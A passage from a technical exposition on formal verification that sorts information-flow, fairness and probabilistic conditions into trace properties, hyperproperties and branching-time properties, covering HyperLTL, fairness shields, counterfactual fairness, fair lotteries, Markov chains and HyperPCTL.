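The formula is true of Bank A, because at moment 1 both PINs are still possible at the next step. It is false of Bank B, because the two paths that branch off at moment 0 don't show a PIN at the next step, and by moment 1 the PIN is settled. No HyperLTL formula can distinguish the banks, so none can express this property. A customer might well care about the difference, since someone who could read Bank B's memory at moment 1 would learn the PIN before she did.

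CTL\* can't express "the system can create a new secret midway" either, and a small change to the merging argument for observational determinism shows why. Take a machine that splits at its first step into two branches with different secrets, and let each branch show one public signal later. The property holds exactly when the two signals come at the same time. But for any CTL\* formula, we can choose two different times that the formula doesn't distinguish, so expressing the property needs a logic like HyperCTL\*.

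In *Flavours of Sequential Information Flow*, Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2021) study a secrecy *rule* that changes midway: y must be independent of x until the system changes state, and z must be independent of x from then on. "Independent" here means that any possible values of the two variables can occur together, much as in GNI. They prove that HyperLTL can't express most versions of this rule. Part of the reason is that different runs may change state at different times, while a HyperLTL formula is evaluated at the same time step on all its traces. But all the versions are still hyperproperties, because they are conditions on the set of traces.

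### Sorting the notions of privacy

The next table assumes that the traces record high and low events but not hidden state, refusals or the scheduler's choices.

| Notion of privacy | Class | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noninference, SNNI, GNI, observational determinism | hyperproperty | record low events and compare them with the possible runs |
| Failure-based version of SNNI | branching-time | also recognise when the system refuses an action |
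| BSNNI, BNDC | branching-time | also copy the system partway through a run and test the copies |
| Versions of BSNNI and BNDC with branching bisimulation | branching-time | also undo steps |
| The system can create a new secret midway | branching-time | only record public values; the branching determines when the secret comes into being |

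## Where does fairness across runs belong?

Some conditions of fairness between people are trace properties and some are hyperproperties. Others need probabilities or a causal model as well as the possible runs. The word also has an unrelated meaning in concurrent programming, where a scheduler is *fair* if every process that keeps asking for its turn keeps getting one:

G F asks → G F served

This kind of fairness is a trace property, specifically a liveness property. A scheduler can be fair in this sense and still make one process wait a millisecond and another a year.

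### Treating similar applicants alike

Suppose a bank handles one loan application per run, and the trace records the applicant's group (such as race or gender), her finances and the decision. An algorithm is *individually fair*, in the definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give, if it makes similar predictions for similar individuals. For yes-or-no decisions we can write

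∀π. ∀π′. similar(π, π′) → (accept_π ↔ accept_π′)

This requirement is a 2-safety hyperproperty because showing a violation takes two traces. If "similar" means "the same in everything except group", the formula has the form of observational determinism, with the group as the secret and the decision as the public output.

Self-composition therefore works here too. *CertiFair* (2022) joins two copies of a neural network into a product network that takes a pair of applicants and returns both decisions. A standard tool can then search for an unfair pair.

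How "similar" is defined matters. If it means "credit scores within ten points of each other", applicants with scores of 500 and 510 must get the same decision, and so must those with 510 and 520. The same reasoning extends to every other score, so the bank has to accept everyone or no one. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) handles borderline cases by making the condition depend on how confident the network is in its decision.

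The classification also depends on what counts as a run. If one run contains a whole year's applications, "no two similar applicants this year got different decisions" is a trace property. But that trace property only covers people who applied that year, while the hyperproperty covers every pair who could have applied.

### Equal rates across runs and within runs

*Demographic parity* requires a decision-maker to accept the same proportion of each group. In this example, two offices each have two equally likely runs of ten applications. The table shows how many applicants from groups a and b each office accepts.

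| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Gap within each run | Gap across both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North office | a: 5 of 5, b: 0 of 5 | a: 0 of 5, b: 5 of 5 | 1 and 1 | 5/10 − 5/10 = 0 |
| South office | a: 0 of 1, b: 0 of 9 | a: 9 of 9, b: 1 of 1 | 0 and 0 | 9/10 − 1/10 = 0.8 |

The north office accepts both groups at the same rate overall but is as biased as possible in each run. The south office treats the groups equally in each run, but it accepts 90% of group a and 10% of group b overall because most of group b applies in the run where it rejects everyone.

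"The gap within every run is at most 0.1" is a trace property, but "the gap across all runs is at most 0.1" is not, because the north office meets it with both runs and fails it if we remove either one. As with a limit on mean response time, one run can make up for another. The second requirement is a hyperproperty if every run counts equally. If some runs are more likely than others, we need the trace distribution, which gives the probability of each set of traces.

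A *fairness shield* enforces the version within runs. It is a program that sees each applicant's group and the decision that a classifier recommends, and can overrule the recommendation. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, define the bias of a finite run τ, for demographic parity, as

φ(τ) = | accepted_a / applied_a − accepted_b / applied_b |

and require φ(τ) ≤ κ for every possible run τ of a given length T. Among the shields that guarantee this, they choose the one with the lowest expected cost of overruling. They compute it backwards from the end of the run, where the remaining cost is zero if the bias is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before that, the shield compares the expected cost of letting each decision stand with the cost of reversing it. Only the four counts in the formula matter, not the order of the applicants, which keeps the computation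 manageable.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets about income, criminal reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with limits κ from 0.05 to 0.2. They used runs of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to be qualified. The shielded classifiers never broke the limit, while the unshielded ones broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

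A violation within a run doesn't prove that the classifier is biased, though. If a lender accepts every applicant with probability 1/2, and 50 people from each group apply, the gap between their acceptance rates exceeds 0.1 in about 27% of runs by chance. The shield removes these accidental gaps too, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. With a limit of 0.1, the shields for demographic parity reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than 9 percentage points on every dataset, but on the credit data, with gender as the protected attribute, the shields for equal opportunity reduced it by more than 50 points.

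Fair periods can also add up to an unfair total. If the south office's two runs are successive quarters of one long run, each quarter has a gap of 0 and the half-year has a gap of 0.8. Cano and colleagues give a similar example, which shows why reusing the same shield each period doesn't guarantee fairness over time. In simulations of ten periods of 50 decisions, a reused shield met the cumulative limit for demographic parity in about 96% of cases. A shield recomputed each period from the record so far met it in all cases.

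These shields tend to leave the gap close to the limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) therefore adds a long-term target. A hiring firm might tolerate a proportion of women between 0.4 and 0.6 after the first hundred decisions, which is a safety property, and also want the proportion to approach 0.5 in the limit, which is a liveness property. Both are trace properties. An *energy shield* reverses decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the record gets further from the target. Over 500 decisions, averaged over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and classifier, the energy shield ended with a gap of 0.026 after about 25 interventions. The reused shield ended with a gap of 0.036 after about 24, and the recomputed one with a gap of 0.072 after about 6. But because the energy shield acts at random, it only makes unfair runs unlikely,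 while the older shields can rule them out when the run has a fixed length.

### Estimating fairness from samples

To find the gap across all runs, one can sample. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, propose a logic in which averages, maxima and minima over runs replace "for every trace" and "there is a trace". Their tests are on security, and they mention fairness as another application. In their logic, the gap in demographic parity is

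| E π_a. accept(π_a) − E π_b. accept(π_b) |

where E means the average over randomly drawn runs, here restricted to applicants from one group. The number of samples needed for an average depends on the required precision and not on the size of the system. By the bound that they use (Hoeffding's inequality), about 22,000 applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within 0.02 with 95% confidence.

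Nested formulas take far more computation. In one test, Ahmadian and Torfah estimated an attacker's chance of guessing a password with the best single guess, which is the maximum over guesses of an average over users. With 10¹² possible passwords, their tool needed 37 million samples and 322 seconds. It estimated the chance at 0.052, within the tolerance of 0.02 of the true value, 0.050. Another test measured how much a simulated 16-bit chip's power consumption reveals about its secret key. The tool needed 341 million samples and 23 minutes, and its estimate was 21.2 millivolts. The true value was 22, and the tolerance was 4.

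Individual fairness is harder to establish by sampling, because one unfair pair violates it. If such pairs are rare, even a large sample may contain none.

A regulator may also have only one run to look at. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that watch a single long run of decisions and give a range for the system's true bias. The range narrows as the run gets longer. Each update took less than a millisecond in tests on simulated lending and college admissions. To draw conclusions about other runs, the researchers assume that the decision-maker is a Markov chain, whose next step depends only on its current state. If part of the state is hidden, they also assume that the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. Without such assumptions, someone who watched only Run 1 at the north office could not know that Run 2 balances it.

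### Counterfactual fairness

A rejected applicant may ask whether the bank would have accepted *her* if she had belonged to another group. Comparing her with a similar applicant from that group may not answer this, because her group may have affected the features that make the two similar.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race treats any two owners of red cars alike. But some members of that race pay more than they would if they were of another race, because they would not have chosen a red car. In a linear model, including race in the calculation removes this unfairness because the insurer can then separate aggression from a preference for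 red cars.

To make the question precise, Kusner and colleagues assume a *causal model*. It consists of hidden background variables U, observable variables, and equations that determine each observable variable from its causes. A prediction Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with group A = a and other features X = x, for every possible prediction y and any other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

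The subscript A←a′ means that we set the group to a′ in the equations. To calculate the right-hand side:

1. Infer what we can about the hidden variables U from the person's actual group and features.
2. Change her group to a′ and leave U as it is.
3. Use the equations to work out her new features and the prediction.

Neither the set of possible runs nor the trace distribution is enough to decide whether this condition holds. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) contains a small example that we can recast as two colleges. Each college gives one version of an entrance exam to group a and another to group b. Nobody sits both versions, and everyone who passes gets in.

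| | Half the applicants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Elm College | would pass either version | would fail both |
| Oak College | would pass only a's version | would pass only b's version |

At both colleges, half of each group passes, and this would still be true if an experimenter assigned people to groups at random. The colleges therefore have the same traces with the same probabilities, and both satisfy demographic parity. But only Elm's admissions are counterfactually fair, because changing a person's group would never have changed the result there, whereas at Oak it always would have.

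Bisimulation doesn't distinguish the two colleges either. Suppose each college's model first sets the applicant's group and then, in a hidden step, which half she belongs to. At both colleges, an applicant from either group can then move to a state that leads to a pass or to one that leads to a fail, so the models are bisimilar. They differ in which hidden states under group a and group b belong to the same person, and a transition system doesn't record that. On the visible labels, therefore, counterfactual fairness is neither a hyperproperty nor a branching-time property. If the traces recorded which half an applicant belongs to, counterfactual fairness would be a 2-safety hyperproperty here, requiring the same result for any two applicants from the same half.

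Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent, because any algorithm that satisfies parity can be trivially modified to make it counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies with a counterexample. Suppose a college ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they score above or below their own group's mean, and scores in each group follow a bell curve. This ranking satisfies demographic parity, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person gets and the score she would have got in the other group. Her rank would have been the same if ρ = 1, but if ρ = 0.5, someone two standard deviations above her group's mean could expect to be only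 one above the mean in the other group. Nobody observes both scores, so the data don't determine ρ. Silva thinks the claim of equivalence rests on mistaking a convenient mathematical quantity, such as a person's rank within her group, for a real hidden cause that would have stayed the same in the other group.

Data can still provide evidence against counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions where sex and the other variables have no hidden common cause. Under that assumption, unequal admission rates for men and women rule out counterfactual fairness, although equal rates are not enough to establish it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead calculates the range of unfairness compatible with the data and a causal diagram.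 This range generally gets wider with fewer assumptions.

### Fair chances

Sometimes no outcome treats two people alike. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this form against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which relies on expected utility theory. Diamond thought it better to toss a coin than to give the good to one person outright, because a toss gives both a fair chance.

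Let trace A be the history in which Ann gets the kidney and trace B the one in which Bob does. Suppose a function u scores each trace, and Ann gets the kidney with probability q. The expected score is

V(q) = q · u(A) + (1 − q) · u(B)

If each result has a score of 10, then giving the kidney to Ann (q = 1) or to Bob (q = 0) scores 10, and so does tossing a coin, since 5 + 5 = 10. The same happens for any common score c, since qc + (1 − q)c = c. Letting u penalise inequality doesn't make the coin toss score higher than the alternatives, because both results are equally unequal. Giving the results different scores doesn't either, because the average of two numbers is never larger than both. These changes fail because expected value is *linear* in the trace distribution, so the value of a mixture is always the same mixture of the values.

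Expected utility theory builds this in through its *independence axiom*, which implies that two equally good options remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. If "give it to Ann" and "give it to Bob" are equally good, each can be mixed half and half with "give it to Bob". The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is giving it to Bob for certain, so the axiom makes the toss no better than the gift. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the axiom.

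A function of the whole distribution can prefer the toss. One example is the smaller of the two chances:

W(q) = min(q, 1 − q)

W is 0 for either gift and 1/2 for the toss. No function u on these two traces has W as its expected value, since an expected value that is 0 for both gifts would also be 0 for the toss. The set of traces isn't enough to calculate W either, because a fair toss has the same set as a lottery that favours Ann by 99 to 1. Both satisfy the hyperproperty "either patient could get the kidney".

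If the hospital can waste the kidney, W alone ranks a lottery that gives each patient a 1% chance and otherwise throws the kidney away (0.01) above giving it to Ann (0). Adding the total chance that someone gets the kidney to W fixes this problem. Giving it to Ann then scores 1, the toss 1.5 and the wasteful lottery 0.03. The sum still isn't linear, because W isn't.

A defender of expected value can reply that a fair chance is worth nothing once the outcome is fixed. If Ann wins the coin toss, she has the kidney and Bob doesn't, just as if the hospital had given it to her outright. If Bob wins, the result is equally good. Since neither result is better than giving Ann the kidney outright, it is hard to see how tossing the coin could be better overall.

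One answer is that this argument compares the results one at a time and so leaves out what Bob would object to. If the hospital simply picks Ann, he can complain that it gave his equal claim no weight, but he can't say that after losing a fair toss. A single trace doesn't show this difference, just as it doesn't show that a program leaks a secret. The philosopher John Broome would instead include the unfairness in the description of the outcome, so that the results are no longer equally good.

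Another answer is that chances have value for the people who have them. Suppose the good is $100, and Ann and Bob each value a half chance of it at $50. Someone who judges policies by what people's prospects are worth to them should then consider the toss as good as giving each of them $50. If she dislikes inequality enough to consider giving one of them the whole $100 only as good as giving each $40, she should prefer the toss. But if Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that each values a half chance at only $30, she should prefer to give one of them the $100 outright. On this view, the case for the coin depends on whether her dislike of inequality is stronger than their dislike of risk.

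Anyone who values fair chances also has to decide whether past chances count. Suppose the coin has landed in Ann's favor and the hospital applies W only to what can still happen. Giving her the kidney now scores 0 and tossing again scores 1/2, so the hospital should toss again after every result. It can stop only if it counts the chance Bob had before the first toss.

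## Do probabilities change the sorting?

A transition system doesn't include how likely each step is, and adding these probabilities moves some values from one class to the other. In a finite model where every step has a fixed probability, "always recoverable" depends only on how likely the histories are, and no longer on where they branch. But some conditions that can be stated only with probabilities do depend on where histories branch, because they concern when an uncertain outcome is settled.

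### Trace distributions

A *Markov chain* is a transition system in which each step has a probability and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These products determine the trace distribution, including the probability of the set of traces on which the traveller eventually gets home.

Two chains are *probabilistically trace equivalent* when they have the same trace distribution. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) note in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* that this holds if, for every finite sequence of labels, the probability that a trace begins with it is the same in both chains. *Probabilistic bisimulation* sorts states into groups so that states in the same group have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each group at the next step. Bisimilar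 chains have the same trace distribution, but chains with the same trace distribution may not be bisimilar. Algorithms can decide either equivalence in polynomial time.

With probabilities, conditions on the trace distribution play the role of hyperproperties. A condition is branching-time if it always holds for both or neither of two bisimilar chains, but can hold for only one of two chains with the same trace distribution.

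### Machines A and B with probabilities

Suppose that in Machine A, the traveller in s stays there or goes home, each with probability 1/2. In Machine B, she stays, goes home or falls into the trap, each with probability 1/3.

In Machine A, the chance that she is still in s after n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0, so a trace that is blank for ever has probability 0. In Machine B, she also leaves s with probability 1, but she is as likely to end up in the trap as at home, so a trace that is blank for ever has probability 1/2. As long as every step has a positive probability, changing the numbers still gives such a trace probability 0 in Machine A and a positive probability in Machine B.

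*Total variation distance* measures such differences by the largest gap between the probabilities that two chains give to the same set of traces. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that this distance is zero exactly when the chains are trace equivalent. For these two machines it is 1/2, which is the difference between their probabilities of producing the blank trace.

A postcard reader who knows the probabilities also learns more than one who knows only which traces are possible. By the fifth card from Machine B, the traveller has taken four steps. She is still in s with probability 1/81 and in the trap with probability 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81 = 40/81. If all five cards are blank, the chance that she can still get home is therefore 1/41.

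### "Always recoverable" in a finite chain

In a finite Markov chain, p is always recoverable exactly when p happens infinitely often with probability 1:

AG EF p holds ⇔ Pr(G F p) = 1

1. Suppose that p is always recoverable and the chain has N states. From each reachable state, a shortest path to p takes fewer than N steps and has a positive probability. Let c be the smallest of these probabilities. Since there are finitely many states, c is positive too.
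2. Whatever has happened so far, the chance that p doesn't occur in the next N moments is at most 1 − c. The chance that it stays away for k such periods in a row is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which shrinks to 0. So p occurs with probability 1. The same argument applies after every occurrence, so p happens infinitely often with probability 1.
3. Now suppose that p is not always recoverable. Some path leads to a state from which p is unreachable, and this path has a positive probability d. The probability that p happens infinitely often is then at most 1 − d.

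The right-hand side depends only on the trace distribution. So if two finite chains have the same trace distribution, either both satisfy the condition that p is always recoverable or neither does, and the condition is no longer a branching-time one.

The equivalence also follows from a limit theorem in RWTH Aachen's lecture course *Advanced model checking*. With probability 1, a finite chain enters a *bottom component* and then visits every state in it infinitely often. A bottom component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain can't leave. Machine A has one bottom component, consisting of g, and Machine B has another, consisting of the trap.

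Katoen points out in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that in finite chains, whether an event of this kind has probability 1 depends only on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are. The check therefore doesn't require accurate probabilities, but it also doesn't show how long the event will take. If the traveller in Machine A has a one-in-a-million chance of going home each day, her return is certain, but the average wait is about 2,700 years.

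### Where the equivalence fails

Katoen adds that infinite chains are different. Suppose a boat starts at a dock on an infinitely long canal. Each hour, the wind blows it one kilometre, east with probability 2/3 or west with probability 1/3. Let p hold at the dock. The boat can return to the dock from any position, so p is always recoverable.

Yet the boat drifts away. Let r be the probability that it ever gets one kilometre west of its present position. It either moves west at once or moves east and then has two kilometres to make up:

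r = 1/3 + (2/3) r²

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the eastward drift makes 1/2 the right one. The boat returns with probability (1/2)ⁿ from n kilometres east of the dock, and with probability 1 from anywhere west of it. After leaving the dock, it comes back with probability (1/3) · 1 + (2/3) · (1/2) = 2/3. The chance of at least k returns is (2/3)ᵏ, so the boat returns infinitely often with probability 0. Step 1 of the proof fails because the chance of a return has no positive minimum. The exact probabilities matter here as well. If east and west were equally likely, the boat would return infinitely often with probability 1, even though its possible moves would be the same.

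On infinite chains, "always recoverable" is again a branching-time condition. Suppose that each time a second boat is at the dock, a hidden current carries it off for good with probability 1/3. Otherwise it moves one kilometre away, and from then on each move is towards the dock with probability 2/3. If the labels show only whether a boat is at the dock, both boats have the same trace distribution. The reason is that the first boat's successful trips also have this homeward drift. Given that it will return from n kilometres east, the chance that its next move is west is

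(1/3) · (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1/2)ⁿ = 2/3

But only the first boat can always return, since nothing brings the second one back once the current has taken it.

### A coin tossed early or late

Even in small finite chains, some conditions on chances depend on the branching. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in secret and announces the result at moment 2. She tosses it between moments 0 and 1 in one chain, and between moments 1 and 2 in the other. The labels are blank until the announcement, so both chains give probability 1/2 to "blank, blank, heads" and 1/2 to "blank, blank, tails". The table shows the chance of heads in the state each chain has reached.

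| Moment | Early toss | Late toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 or 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (result shows) | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

Let p stand for heads, and consider the condition "until the result shows, p has at least an even chance". PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, can express it:

P₌₁ [ G ( shown ∨ P≥½ (F p) ) ]

The inner part, P≥½ (F p), is true in a state if the probability of eventually reaching p from that state is at least 1/2. The late toss satisfies the condition, but the early toss violates it because half the time the coin has already landed tails at moment 1. Matched states in bisimilar chains have the same probability of reaching p, so either both chains satisfy the condition or neither does. It is a branching-time condition, and it can matter to a patient who wants a real chance of a kidney right up to the announcement.

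Fatmi and colleagues prove something close to the claim that such pairs exist only because their probabilities match exactly. They allow the probability of each existing step to change independently, and show that if two states stay trace equivalent under all such changes, they are also bisimilar under all of them. Testing arbitrarily small changes is enough. The two tosses fail this test because biasing only the early coin to 0.51 would give the chains different trace distributions. The result is useful when each probability is measured separately, with its own error. But if the same coin is tossed either early or late, any bias affects both chains equally, and they remain trace equivalent without being bisimilar.

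Economists have studied preferences between such chains. David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave a theory in which a person may care when uncertainty resolves, even if the chances of the outcomes are the same. In a simple case with no payoffs before the end, the value of a state is

V(now) = f( average of V(next) )

Let heads be worth 1 and tails 0. If f(x) = x², the early toss is worth f(1/2) = 1/4 at moment 0. The late toss is worth 1/4 at moment 1 and therefore f(1/4) = 1/16 at moment 0, so this person prefers the early toss. With f(x) = √x she prefers the late toss, which is worth about 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the early one. If f(x) = x, both are worth 1/2, as ordinary expected utility implies.

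The two trace distributions are identical, so no function of the trace distribution, linear or not, can reproduce her preference. A preference for early or late resolution therefore depends on more than the trace distribution, whereas a non-linear function of that distribution was enough to capture caring about fair chances.

### Probabilistic noninterference

Probabilities also make secrecy conditions stricter. The program that sets l to either h, 0 or 1 satisfies generalized noninterference. But if it picks each of the three options with equal probability, l is 1 with probability 2/3 when h = 1 and 1/3 when h = 0. Someone who can run it many times with the same secret can work out the secret.

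*Probabilistic noninterference* rules this out. Clarkson and Schneider state it for any two starting states s₁ and s₂ that look the same to a low observer and any finite trace t:

Pr_{s₁}([t]_L) = Pr_{s₂}([t]_L)

Here [t]_L is the set of finite traces that look like t to her. The condition compares the trace distributions from different starting states, so it doesn't depend on the branching. If the system has finitely many states, a finite set of finite traces with their probabilities can prove a violation. With infinitely many states, determining a single probability may take infinitely many traces.

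Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, give a classic example with two threads:

while h > 0 do h := h − 1; l := 2   ‖   l := 1

The final value of l is 1 only if the left thread finishes before the right one does anything. Suppose each test, subtraction and assignment takes one step, and a scheduler picks either unfinished thread with probability 1/2 at each step. The left thread needs 2h + 2 steps, so the probability of a final 1 is (1/2)²ʰ⁺². This is 1/4 for h = 0, 1/16 for h = 1 and 1/4,096 for h = 5. Both results are possible for every h, but an observer can infer the secret h from how often each occurs.

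The logic HyperPCTL extends PCTL by giving names to states, so that one formula can compare probabilities from several of them. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour write probabilistic noninterference in it as

∀σ. ∀σ′. (l_σ ∧ l_σ′) → P[ G ( P(X l_σ) = P(X l_σ′) ) ] = 1

If two runs start in states that both show the low label l, then with probability 1, at every moment, the chance of seeing l at the next step must be the same in both runs.

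This condition differs from Clarkson and Schneider's because it compares the two runs step by step. Suppose a secret bit determines whether a system tosses the hidden coin early or late, and let l mean "tails is not showing". The observer sees the same trace distribution whatever the bit is, so the system satisfies Clarkson and Schneider's version. But the chance of l at the next step is 0 after an early toss that landed tails and 1/2 before a late toss, so the system violates the HyperPCTL version. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour note that the formula is a simplified form of the one for probabilistic bisimulation, and that most proofs of probabilistic noninterference establish such a bisimulation. That method is safe but can reject systems that leak nothing to an observer who only records outputs.

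When requiring exactly equal output probabilities is too strict, one can measure how much they differ. Ahmadian and Torfah use the largest difference in output probabilities between any two runs with the same low inputs. This difference is 1/3 for the program with three options, and a designer can set a limit on it.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can affect the published result of a study. A randomised algorithm 𝒜 is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one entry and any set S of outputs,

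Pr[𝒜(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[𝒜(D₂) ∈ S]

If ε = 0, the two output distributions must be identical, as in probabilistic noninterference. A larger ε permits some influence, which researchers need in order to learn anything from a study.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate the definition with a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant tosses a coin. On tails, she answers truthfully. On heads, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who did the activity answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who didn't with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so the survey is (ln 3)-differentially private. The researcher can still estimate how common the activity is. If a share q of participants did it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so if 40% answer "yes", the estimate of q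 is 30%.

In HyperPCTL, the requirement is

∀σ. ∀σ′. similar(σ, σ′) → P(F (output ∈ S)_σ) ≤ e^ε · P(F (output ∈ S)_σ′)

This is a condition on trace distributions, and the set of possible traces is not enough to check it. If participants lied only once in a million answers, each answer would still be possible for everyone, but the ratio would be 999,999.

Checking a fixed HyperPCTL formula on a finite Markov chain takes polynomial time. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm uses self-composition, with one copy of the chain for each named state, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of named states.

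### One policy or several?

Unlike a Markov chain, a Markov decision process has an agent that chooses actions, as in the work on safe exploration. Each policy turns the process into a Markov chain with its own trace distribution, so a condition on the process has to specify which policies it concerns.

Suppose the traveller in Machine A decides each day whether to stay or go home. Under the policy "always stay", she gets home with probability 0, although she could leave on any day. The trace distribution of the policy she follows therefore doesn't show whether she could go home. A policy that picks every available action with some fixed positive probability turns a finite process into a finite chain with the same possible steps. She may never want to follow this random policy, but the earlier equivalence applies to the chain it produces. So p is always recoverable in the process exactly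 when p happens infinitely often with probability 1 under the random policy.

Trace equivalence can also be extended to such processes in more than one way. The usual definition requires that for each policy in one process, some policy in the other produces the same trace distribution. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) describes an alternative that treats each finite trace separately, so different policies may match different traces. Suppose a policy in one process gives trace x a chance of 1/2 and trace y a chance of 0, while in the other process x and y have equal chances under every policy. No single policy in the second process can match both chances, but one policy might match the chance of x and another the chance of y.

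Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, give an example where the number of policies decides what a condition means. A robot crosses a grid by a fixed route while a janitor moves around and may block it. To require that the janitor make no difference, one compares two janitor policies, σ₁ and σ₂:

∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. Pr^{σ₁}(F target) ≈ Pr^{σ₂}(F target)

The condition would be trivially true if both sides used the same policy. With two policies, it holds if the janitor starts in the far corner, where he is too far away to interfere in time, and fails if he starts one square closer. The check took 53 seconds on a 200 by 200 grid with about 8 million states.

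A single policy can sometimes behave like two different policies, because it may remember where it started. In another of their examples, runs from two starting states pass through the same state, where the policy chooses an action. A policy without memory must treat both runs alike there, so both have the same chance of reaching the target, but a policy with memory can choose a different action for each. If the starting state is the secret, the policy then leaks it, much like the scheduler that cooperates with an eavesdropper.

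### What an algorithm can decide

No algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula on Markov decision processes. Gerlach and colleagues therefore study *relational properties*, which compare weighted sums of the chances of reaching certain states, or of visiting them infinitely often. For instance, a relational property can ask whether some policy reaches two targets with equal probability. Their method for reachability has three main steps:

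1. Rewrite the comparison as a single number, such as the chance of one target minus the chance of the other.
2. Extend the states to record which targets the run has already visited, and compute the largest and smallest values of this number that any policy can achieve.
3. Check whether the required value lies between them. If it does, some policy achieves it by choosing at random at the start between the policies for the two extremes.

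The third step depends on policies being able to use both chance and memory. If they can use neither, even deciding whether some policy makes two probabilities equal is NP-complete. The problem is easier when policies can use both.

| Relational property with one comparison | Cost over all policies |
|---|---|
| Chances of reaching target states | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time |
| Chances of visiting target states infinitely often | NP-complete |
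| Either kind, with a fixed number of different target sets | polynomial time |
| Either kind, if no run can leave a target state | polynomial time |
| Either kind, if each probability has its own policy | polynomial time |

In tests, their tool was often orders of magnitude faster than two earlier ones. For an attack that infers a secret from running time, it handled a model with 307,175 states in 25 seconds. One of the earlier tools ran out of memory and the other was still running after an hour, although both consider only policies that use no memory or randomness.

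A policy in these models can also stand for an unknown environment. John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin is to toss it twice, start again if the results agree, and otherwise return the first result. The method is exactly fair if the bias never changes. Gerlach and colleagues let a policy vary the chance of 0 between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. Using their tool, they find that some policies make 0 and 1 unequally likely, but that the two chances stay within 0.1 of each other under every policy. For example, the method returns 0 about 52% of the time if the policy uses 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second.

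Another test concerns a ring of computers that pass tokens to their neighbours and merge any that meet, until one token is left. The usual check is that the ring reaches a single token with probability 1. A faulty ring in which one computer never passes its token on also meets that condition. Requiring neighbouring computers to have equal chances of holding a token infinitely often detects the fault.

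Relational properties can compare how often two secrets lead to a given output. But they can't nest one probability inside another, so they can't express the step-by-step version of probabilistic noninterference.

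## Can a fuller description of outcomes put these values back into single traces?

If each history records only who got the kidney, no average over histories can favour a fair coin toss. The histories may leave out too much, and we can add to them in two ways. We can record the model's hidden state at every moment, which turns branching-time conditions into hyperproperties but not into trace properties. Or we can record in each history what else was possible at the time. This produces trace properties, but they are only as reliable as the model we took the possibilities from.

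### Recording the hidden state

Clarkson and Schneider can count bisimulation-based conditions such as BNDC as hyperproperties because their traces contain more than those of Focardi and Gorrieri.

Focardi and Gorrieri use traces that contain only visible actions. They compare two small systems that differ in the same way as Milner's vending machines. In the early-choice system, action a leads either to a state that allows only b or to a state that allows only c. In the late-choice system, a leads to a single state that allows both.

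Clarkson and Schneider's traces record more, since each entry contains both the current state and the label of the step the system takes from it. The table numbers the states and leaves out what happens after the second step.

| System | Traces of labels | Traces with states |
|---|---|---|
| Early choice | a, b and a, c | (1, a), (2, b) and (1, a), (3, c) |
| Late choice | a, b and a, c | (1, a), (2, b) and (1, a), (2, c) |

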